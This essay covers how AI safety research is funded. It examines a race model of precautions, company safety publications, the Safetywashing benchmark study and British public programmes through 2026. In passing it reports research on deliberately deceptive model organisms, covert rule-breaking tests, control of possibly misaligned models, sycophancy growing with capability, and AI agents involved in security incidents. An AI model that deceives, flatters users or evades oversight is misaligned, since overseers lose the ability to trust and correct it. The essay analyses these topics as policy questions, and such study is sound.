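The general formula comes from the same comparison. Cutting precautions by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

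*s* = μ/(*en*), or full precautions if this comes to more than 1.

With five teams instead of two, precautions fall to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If there are still two teams but half the enmity between them, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. If both teams can see each other's capability, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 takes precautions of only 0.3, because at that level the rival could catch up only by abandoning precautions altogether. The average lead between two teams is a third, so the risk of disaster is 67 per cent. It is also 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability. A government that publishes how far each developer has got could therefore do harm, though Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

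These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The model has one race with one prize, and no customers, courts or regulators. Every precaution slows a team down, and at full enmity a team loses no more from a disaster than from coming second. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that without a first-mover advantage, companies have less reason to hurry. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a leader that is far enough ahead could slow down and still stay ahead.

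The model leaves out public research, but this is easy to add. Suppose a government laboratory gives both teams a free technique that raises the chance of a working AI by 0.2 without slowing anyone down. In the two-team example, each team's best response is to cut its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3, so both teams gain speed and the risk stays at 50 per cent. If a law had held precautions at 0.5, the technique would have cut the risk to 30 per cent. Real developers are unlikely to offset the technique so exactly, but in a close race public money for safety research probably achieves more alongside rules than on its own.

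### What three companies published

The model represents precautions as a single number, but real companies choose between many kinds of research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and put each paper in the category that fitted best.

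| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people find it hard to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | Find out how a model reaches its outputs | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models working on unusual or misleading inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Detect and limit attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
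| Honesty | Make models report accurately what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that allow stronger guarantees than today's | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build a model with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it pursues the wrong goals | 0 |

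The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. For each area, Delaney and colleagues asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback makes products more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people preferred. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use. Robustness lets a company sell products for riskier uses such as surgery, and evaluations help it satisfy regulators.

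Interpretability fits this pattern less well, since few customers would notice it. It may help companies recruit, because technical experts admire good work in the field. The history and values of Anthropic, which produced most of the papers, may also be part of the explanation. A company's founders and staff can thus lead it to do research that its commercial interests alone would not explain.

Delaney and colleagues identified three areas where the companies had published little and had weak reasons to do more:

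- **Model organisms.** A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It also creates evidence that it knew of a danger, which a court could use against it after an accident.
- **Multi-agent safety.** When agents from several developers cause harm together, it may be unclear whose fault it was, so no single company expects to bear the blame.
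- **Safety by design.** Proving that a powerful system stays within an acceptable level of risk might require a different kind of AI. That could take many years, while current methods are still selling well.

They expected these areas to progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, universities or civil society. DARPA's AI Forge now covers groups of agents, and a British agency had already put £59 million into safety by design when the paper appeared.

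The counts are a rough guide. One paper more or less would change the findings for the smaller areas, and the search's selection method missed some of DeepMind's work on interactions between agents. Companies also have good reason to keep some robustness research private, because it could help attackers.

Some of the forecasts have held up better than others. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and in April 2025 Google DeepMind made monitoring and restricting possibly misaligned models one of the main defences in its published safety plan. They also thought Anthropic might keep building model organisms against its commercial interest. It did, and in 2025 it trained a model with a hidden objective to test whether teams of its researchers could discover it. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research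 published tests of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's models. Fear of bad publicity seems to have held companies back less than the incentives analysis implied.

### Harm from products in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included research on harm from products that people already use, which may be much of the harm from AI. The study covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six leading American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The study divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half a paper.

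On this adjusted count, safety and reliability made up a larger share of corporate papers (255 of 1,527, or 17 per cent) than of academic ones (438 of 3,578, or 12 per cent). One of Strauss and colleagues' tables appears to give totals of 1,272 and 3,140, but those figures leave out the safety papers. Strauss and colleagues criticise the companies' choice of topics. Corporate work increasingly focused on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while research on bias had come to be done largely by academics.

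A keyword search for sensitive uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, found 67 corporate papers (4 per cent of the corporate total) and 217 academic papers (6 per cent of the academic total). The gap is smaller than the paper's criticism of companies implies. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect and still wrote little on these subjects, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to outsiders' lack of access to data and to the influence of people who worry about catastrophic risks from future models and see the model itself as the source of danger.

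The individual topics better support the commercial explanation. Companies wrote 24 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, and universities wrote 28, but the topic made up twice as large a share of the companies' papers. Companies wrote 8 papers on misinformation and universities wrote 53, which was nearly three times as large a share of the universities' papers. A customer who notices a wrong answer may cancel, while misinformation mostly harms other people. This pattern fits Askell and colleagues' argument about harm to outsiders, though the numbers are small and the search was crude. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

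Only six corporate papers dealt with behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper in the sample dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, even though the companies have records of what users say to their products. Companies can study these questions when they want to. Just as the sample ended, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT, including a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Anthropic has built a tool for analysing conversations without exposing users' identities, but according to Strauss and colleagues it covers people who use Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build products on its models.

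A ministry cannot fill this gap with grants alone, because even a well-funded university has no logs to study. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access, in which approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would want legal protection in return, since their logs could be used against them in court. American banks already have such protection when they report suspicious transactions.

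Companies also strongly influence what other researchers read. Their papers in the sample averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for universities' papers. But companies may be becoming less open. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position. If a company keeps a safety result to itself, others can't benefit from it, and a public funder may unknowingly pay for the same work again.

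### Safety research or product development

The popularity of human feedback raises an awkward question for anyone counting safety papers. A model that does what its user asks is safer in one sense, and it is also simply a better product. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title for the practice of presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. They tried to measure how easily a company could do it, in three steps:

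1. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model. Tests that best separated strong models from weak ones counted for more.
2. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, a standard test that is meant to measure some aspect of safety.
3. They calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation.

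If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *m* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For four models whose rankings differ only in the order of the top two, it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers use to check whether a model answers as people would like, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.62. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two alignment benchmarks behaved much like capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The same was true of about half the benchmarks in the study, including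 TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and had a correlation of 0.81.

Scores on other safety tests were unrelated to capability or got worse as it increased. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's opinion, scores had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives its answers 70 per cent confidence. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a language test, while another had a correlation of only 0.20. A company that reported the first measure could present a more accurate model as a better-calibrated one.

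Ren and colleagues set out the case that much alignment work is really "business alignment", because it fits models to people's preferences about summaries, code and editing. The usual reply distinguishes a system's capability from what some call its aimability, which is how readily people can direct it towards a chosen goal. A highly capable system that nobody can direct would be dangerous, so research on directing it is safety research even if customers like the result. Ren and colleagues answer that current benchmarks do not measure aimability separately from capability. This criticism of the benchmarks leaves open whether such a separate quality exists.

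Readers raised a more technical objection under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study authors' online summary. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have usually had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. Similarly, new cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, though neither improvement causes the other. One reader also noted that a researcher could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by picking models that had received special safety treatment. One author agreed that the correlations don't show causation and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding which problems will persist as models grow.

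Another reader pointed out that correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. If the best model scores only one point more than the worst, a company has nothing to boast about, even when the ranking follows capability perfectly. The author largely accepted this too.

For a public funder, the study is more useful as a guide to what companies will pay for anyway than as a definition of safety. If a property improves whenever developers build a stronger model, they will improve it without a grant, whether or not it counts as safety. Jaffe's advice to look for a large gap between social and private returns also favours problems such as sycophancy, where the market may even reward the fault. However, the measurements are from 2024, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that truthfulness followed capability more closely in stronger models than in weaker ones, so the list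 of neglected problems would need regular updating.

Votes and ratings also reflect only what people can judge. A user can tell whether a summary reads well, but probably not whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. Research on human feedback includes learning to supervise work that people cannot check. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the parts of this research with near-term benefits over speculative methods, such as having two models argue before a human judge. Research on human feedback can therefore include both product development and work that needs public money. Obedience is not always safe either, because a perfectly obedient model would also help criminals. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which protects the public and the company's reputation but turns some users away.

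### Gifts to public programmes

Companies also support research they do not run. AI companies have contributed to two British public initiatives: the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, and the Biosecurity Lab. Such gifts can be a sensible way to share the cost of a testing method that every developer needs. Askell and colleagues recommended joint work on safety problems partly because it could help companies cooperate where they would otherwise race. Donors also get to know researchers they may want to hire.

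Computing credits with a list price of €1 million may cost a cloud provider far less to give if its machines would otherwise stand idle, and the researchers who use them learn to work with that provider's systems. Access to a model also costs little to give, and outside testers may find faults before customers do. Donors also have political reasons to give, since they look responsible and may hope that voluntary cooperation will make binding rules seem unnecessary. Because any of these reasons could lead to the same donation, an outsider can rarely tell which mattered most.

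A donor can gain influence without asking for it. A laboratory that needs next year's credits may avoid a project that would embarrass the company supplying them. If a company gives €5 million for interpretability on condition that the government matches it, the company also decides how €5 million of public money is spent. Funding for evaluations is especially sensitive. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to design them only partly solves the problem, they argue, because companies may prefer to hire the more lenient ones. They conclude that governments and philanthropists should support work on evaluations however much companies spend on it.

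The usual safeguard against donor influence is to exclude donors from choosing projects. In 2019 Amazon agreed to pay up to half of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI run by the National Science Foundation, and the foundation selected the grants without Amazon. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler still objected in *Nature* that companies should not have the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. An independent panel can choose the best proposals on a topic, but the topic is set before the panel reviews them.

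Pooling gifts makes a programme less dependent on any one donor. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with an outside organisation to administer the grants. Pooling does less to protect research that would embarrass the whole industry, because the companies share an interest in avoiding the embarrassment. A public body can protect itself further by taking the money in advance, publishing the terms, and paying for its core work from taxes so that losing a donor would not force it to close.

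Access to models is harder to protect than funding, because a company can withdraw access at any time or offer outsiders an older model than the one it uses itself. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. A public programme can refuse such terms, but it may then have no model to study. Governments could avoid this problem by giving accredited researchers a legal right of access, as other laws already require independent testing of drugs and aircraft.

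## British funding since 2023

Britain first sought access to companies' models by voluntary agreement rather than by law. In 2023 it set up a public body to test them, and it has since paid for research on alignment, mathematical guarantees and defence against misuse. Ministers first justified these efforts by citing national capability and adoption, but within months they were citing extreme risks. By 2026 they were arguing for protection, investment and independence from foreign suppliers as a single policy.

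### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. Its first purpose was industrial. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities in these models, and hoped businesses and public services would widely adopt safe and reliable ones.

The taskforce's emphasis soon shifted to safety. In May, hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently argued for slowing the race towards very powerful AI, to chair the taskforce. Under him, it concentrated on testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

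Sunak also saw a chance for Britain to lead, and said he wanted it to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. In November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. Britain could not outspend American companies on building models, but it could afford to lead in testing them, because hardly any government had a team able to do so.

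Several companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the institute this access, which it had no legal power to require. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's page for grant applicants, now advertises the institute's priority access to top models and its more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

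In 2024 the institute also released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which suggests that its aims went beyond giving Britain an advantage.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created in 2023 to fund ambitious research with a high risk of failure, put £59 million into safety by design. David Dalrymple, who designed its Safeguarded AI programme, wanted AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The intended uses were industrial, including electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where better decisions could save a lot of money but bad ones could do serious damage.

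In this method, experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen there. An AI system then proposes a plan, with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof.

For example, a grid's engineers might forecast a peak demand of 30 gigawatts tomorrow, with an error of at most 2. The specification would require supply to cover any demand in that range. If an AI system proposed scheduling 31 gigawatts and holding 1.5 in reserve, the checker would confirm that the total of 32.5 gigawatts is at least 32, and the plan would go ahead. A real proof would have to deal with thousands of generators and power lines and might be very hard to find, but checking it would be far easier. The operator would therefore need to trust the checker but not the AI that wrote the plan.

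The operator would also have to trust the experts' model. If a cold spell pushes demand to 33 gigawatts, more than the model assumes, some customers lose power even though the proof is still valid. DARPA's researchers had the same difficulty with their assumptions about hardware, and a grid is harder to describe than a quadcopter because it includes the weather and millions of customers. Like other formal methods, the approach suits only tasks whose specification people can write down.

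Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme, combines the critical-use motive with a hope of economic gain. Ministers did not choose it. ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to pick a problem, so the programme reflects one researcher's view of AI as much as the government's. ARIA's budget for all subjects is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, according to the spending plans of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025).

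### From Safety to Security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that DSIT wanted the name to reflect serious crime and national security risks, such as AI helping with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle called the changes a logical next step that would help "unleash AI and grow the economy".

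The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been part of the remit in 2023, but only a small part, as most of the institute's effort went into dangerous capabilities. Dropping it still matters to people such as a borrower whom a biased system turns down for a loan, because that harm is already happening and the lender may have little reason to look for it. Existing regulators do not have the institute's access to unreleased models, though ministers could argue that these regulators already handle discrimination and data protection, and that no other British body could test a model's knowledge of weapons.

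Diplomacy probably played a part in the change. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety. But British funding was already focusing more on security before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 ministers launched a Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8.22 million, bringing together universities, intelligence agencies and industry. According to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*, its aims were to strengthen cyber resilience and support growth.

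Although the institute had dropped "safety" from its name, five months later it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem most closely associated with that word.

### The Alignment Project

The institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Canada's safety institute was a partner, as were ARIA, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* sets out three kinds of support:

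- grants of up to £1 million for researchers in any relevant discipline, from computer science to cognitive science
- up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, for experiments that universities could not normally afford
- venture capital from private investors for companies that want to sell solutions to alignment problems

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time, and warned that highly capable systems could act beyond human control. Alongside this argument for protection, the same announcement linked the fund to growth, better public services and skilled jobs.

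#### Checking an answer that nobody can check

The project invited theoretical work from fields that had seldom dealt with AI safety, including cryptography, game theory and computational complexity, the study of how much work it takes to solve or check a problem. Irving's earlier research shows why these fields could help. In 2018, he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, who may be unable to solve the problem alone.

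Suppose one system states the total of a ledger with a million entries, too many for the judge to add up, and a second system disputes it. The first must then state a total for each half of the ledger. If the overall total is wrong, either at least one of the half totals is also wrong or the two do not add up to the overall total, which the judge can check at once. The second system picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first divides that half again. After 20 rounds, a single entry remains, which the judge can look up. A false total will be exposed as long as the second system can tell at each step which half contains the mistake.

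The condition is hard to meet. In a long argument about engineering or medicine, both systems may detect signs of an error without being able to locate it, and then the dishonest one can win. Mathematicians can study when this happens and whether different rules would prevent it. Few companies would pay for that work because it may be years from any product. A university mathematician can do much of it without access to a commercial model.

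#### Who paid and who received

In February 2026 the institute awarded its first grants, to some 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth. Microsoft, the Australian government and several philanthropic and private funders had also joined. The fund averages about £450,000 per project, enough for a small team for a couple of years, though individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

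The institute treated alignment as a public good by paying for research in eight countries. The partners' money made the spending easier to defend at home, because British taxpayers were sharing the cost of research that would benefit people elsewhere.

An advisory board of academics and researchers guides the project. Its members include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. Another member, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, was also a director of OpenAI when the company's contribution was announced. The government did not say in either announcement whether funders had a say in choosing the projects.

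Ministers said in February that a second round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute now tells applicants that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This is a problem for the mathematicians and economists the fund was meant to attract, because a professor who takes on doctoral students in a new field needs some confidence that there will be money after the first grant ends.

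### Is trust what holds businesses back?

At the launch, the government claimed that solving alignment removes "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the point in February 2026. In March, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, promised the fastest AI adoption in the G7, according to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. If the claim about trust is right, alignment research is part of that growth policy.

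Business surveys give it little support. In the Office for National Statistics (ONS) 2023 survey of management practices, the barrier to using AI that British firms named most often was difficulty in finding a use for it (39 per cent), followed by cost (21 per cent) and a lack of expertise (16 per cent). DSIT's research on adoption also found many firms that saw no need for AI. A March 2026 poll by the trade association techUK and the research company Public First found that high upfront costs were among the top barriers for firms of every size (*Budget Bytes*, techUK, 2026).

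AI adoption has also risen while alignment remains unsolved. In a separate ONS survey, the share of businesses using some form of AI rose from 9 per cent in September 2023 to 23 per cent two years later. Most official success stories involve systems for which alignment is a minor problem. For example, the Treasury cites software that helps clinicians analyse about a third of all NHS chest X-rays. The software's purpose is clear, so hospitals mainly need to know whether it is accurate.

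However, the other answers may partly reflect distrust. A solicitor who would never let a model read a contract will not think of contracts as a possible use, and might tell the ONS that the firm has no use for AI. The cost of reviewing every output by hand also comes partly from distrust. In addition, the surveys asked mostly about software that produces text or predictions for a person to look at. Businesses may care much more about alignment when they consider agents that can spend money or change records by themselves.

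Even then, some firms face more than one barrier to using AI. If distrust discourages 150 of 1,000 firms that do not use AI, but 90 of those 150 also lack the money or staff, removing all the distrust would lead at most 60 to start using AI. Those firms would also have to hear about the research, and it would have to address their specific worries, such as leaked customer data or an unclear legal position.

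The government could therefore say that trust is one of several barriers to adoption, and that it will probably matter more as AI systems become more autonomous. Calling it "one of the largest" goes beyond the evidence. Irving's case for the research does not depend on more firms adopting AI.

### A market for assurance

DSIT also hoped that testing AI could become an industry in its own right. In November 2024 it published an estimate that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance and generated about £1.01 billion. Only 84 of them specialised in it, and the rest included consultancies and AI developers. The department thought the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* raised that figure to £18.8 billion in September 2025.

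Ten months of trading cannot explain an increase of £12 billion. Assuming that both forecasts start from £1.01 billion in 2024, the growth they require over 11 years is

(6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5 per cent a year, and

(18.8 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30.5 per cent a year.

The change therefore reflects either a difference of about 12 percentage points in assumed annual growth or a wider definition of assurance. Small changes in the assumed rate have large effects over 11 years, so neither estimate is a reliable basis for a budget. The higher one is better read as what might happen if the obstacles to growth disappeared.

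One obstacle is weak demand, because Britain has no general law requiring companies to have their AI independently tested, and the EU has postponed the duties that might have sent European customers to British testers. Another is that buyers may struggle to judge the quality of an audit. A company that cannot judge an AI system may be no better at judging its auditor, so Akerlof's lemons problem can recur in the market for audits. A less thorough auditor charges less and issues a certificate that looks much the same.

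The roadmap deals mainly with this second obstacle. DSIT proposed to convene professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for AI auditors, a list of the skills they need, and guidance on the information that clients should give them. It also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new testing methods. Better methods would be useful whatever the size of the market, because the industry cannot sell reliable tests until they have been developed. But the fund is only about 1 per cent of what the industry was already thought to generate in a year.

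A forecast of the assurance market's size also provides little information about safety, because sales would rise whether auditors caught more faults or companies just bought more paperwork.

### Under the Cabinet Office

In 2026 a new government under Andy Burnham abolished DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector. The institute is now closer to the Prime Minister, so its warnings may reach him faster. It also shares a department with the officials responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that ministries had just bought, the same ministers would have to answer for both the institute's work and public-sector AI adoption.

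Narayan, who now had a seat at the cabinet table, put protection first in a speech that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports spending on experts, but the factory inspectors had legal powers, while the institute had depended on companies' cooperation since Bletchley. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards.

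### The October 2026 package

Twelve days later the Treasury announced the AI measures in the coming Budget. Events had made it easy to argue for protection against AI risks. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that the disruption took 32 British government services offline temporarily.

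HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the following among its larger items:

| Recipient | Money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, including £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing models, research on their risks, and technical standards |
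| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to defend computer systems |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investing in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI's procurement scheme | £60m | Paying British companies to solve problems for the public sector |

The first four items total £415 million. Only the institute's £120 million, or 29 per cent, is plainly for research on whether AI systems are safe. The other three mostly fund the use of AI to defend people and computers. That work would not make a model refuse a criminal's request, but it can reduce the harm from misused AI. For example, a hospital with fewer software flaws is harder for a criminal with a capable model to attack.

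The Budget papers also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Accident investigators have done much to make flying safer, and a similar body for AI could give researchers evidence from real failures to supplement laboratory tests.

#### How much more the institute will get

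The institute needed the money more than the talk of British leadership suggested. A year earlier, DSIT had planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, just enough to maintain current operations. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth £55 million in 2025/26 prices, about 16 per cent less than the 2025/26 budget. Meanwhile AI companies were releasing more capable models, which take longer to test.

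The extra £120 million would raise the AI Security Institute's budget to £90 million a year if spread over the four years from 2026/27, or to £100 million a year if it covers only the three years from April 2027. HM Treasury did not specify a period for this money, although it specified three years for the £23 million it gave the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effect of AI on jobs and growth. For comparison, UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

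The industry association techUK had lobbied for the increase in its Budget submission, which described the institute as one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. Its members gain from a respected public tester that they do not have to pay for. techUK was less satisfied with the rest of the funding. It noted that the assurance roadmap still had no funding line of its own, although the procurement scheme now covers assurance, and that none of the £128 million for spreading the benefits of AI across the country appeared to reduce what firms pay upfront to adopt it. Upfront cost is one of the barriers businesses mention most often, so if adoption was the government's main aim, the funding did little to address a common obstacle.

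#### The Biosecurity Lab

The lab is to use AI to spot outbreaks and other biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million more. According to Arab48's Arabic news report *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك"* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing resources and credits for its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will also work with Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research.

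Two-thirds of the headline £300 million may therefore arrive in kind. The lab cannot pay a virologist with model credits, but the credits are valuable to biologists who need a lot of computing. The lab may also get trusted access to biological models that ordinary customers cannot use. That access would directly help with protection, because researchers trying to stop an engineered virus need tools at least as good as those of the people who might make one.

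#### Protection, investors and independence

In its announcement, HM Treasury argued that the economic opportunities of AI depend on infrastructure, public services and businesses that can withstand new threats. It said that managing those threats would give investors "confidence to build here" and help drive adoption, and that the same measures would cut Britain's dependence on other countries and help domestic firms grow.

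The link between protection and growth is strongest for cyber security. A company whose website is down cannot sell through it, and the PHP flaws had just shown how quickly AI could take websites down. The claim about investors is harder to check. A data centre developer may well care whether the local power grid can withstand an attack, but also about electricity prices, planning permission and tax. The Treasury did not estimate how much investment better security would attract.

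Independence conflicts with protection in at least one case. Narayan said in the announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the Biosecurity Lab will run largely on models from two American companies because those are among the best available. If the US government restricted exports of the models, or one of the companies changed its terms, the lab would have to find a substitute. Two suppliers are better than one by Edler's definition of sovereignty, but both are subject to the US government.

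### The Sovereign AI Fund

Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies and buys from them, shows the wish for independence most clearly. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the unit would receive up to £500 million, more than twice the £240 million planned for the institute. The unit's fund opened in April 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, gave the reasons in a speech that month, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She described AI as the engine of both economic and military power, said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and concluded that Britain needed greater control over the technology.

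Most of the fund's investments are not in safety research. The first two were in Callosum, which builds infrastructure for AI, and Ineffable Intelligence, a laboratory founded by the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. As a shareholder, the state could gain from both companies even if they did nothing for safety. But if Ineffable Intelligence built a powerful model in Britain, the institute might be able to examine it more easily than a Californian one.

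Agon, a defence company that the fund backed in November 2026, does work closer to assurance. It is building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can cheaply test military AI in simulated situations, such as an enemy disrupting a system's communications. In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, Narayan argued that Agon would give Britain defence AI that was both home-made and "built in the right way". Testing serves both independence and reliability here, since an army that tests its own systems doesn't have to rely on a foreign supplier's claims about how they behave. For the tests to be useful, the simulation must closely resemble a real battlefield, as KI Absicherung's artificial street scenes had to resemble real streets. Investors in the same round valued the company at $450 million, which gives it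 strong commercial reasons to present its tests as sufficient.

The procurement scheme makes the government an early customer for small British AI companies, which keep the intellectual property they create. This helps them grow but limits spillovers. The scheme began with a £100 million competition. According to techUK's figures, the Treasury had raised its planned addition from £60 million to £80 million by Budget day, which would account for the £180 million total the Cabinet Office gave in December.

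The first two contracts, worth £5.1 million in total, are meant to reduce dependence on suppliers. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch AI models without rebuilding the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million to run openly available models for the government on British infrastructure, with the aim of halving the cost per unit of output.

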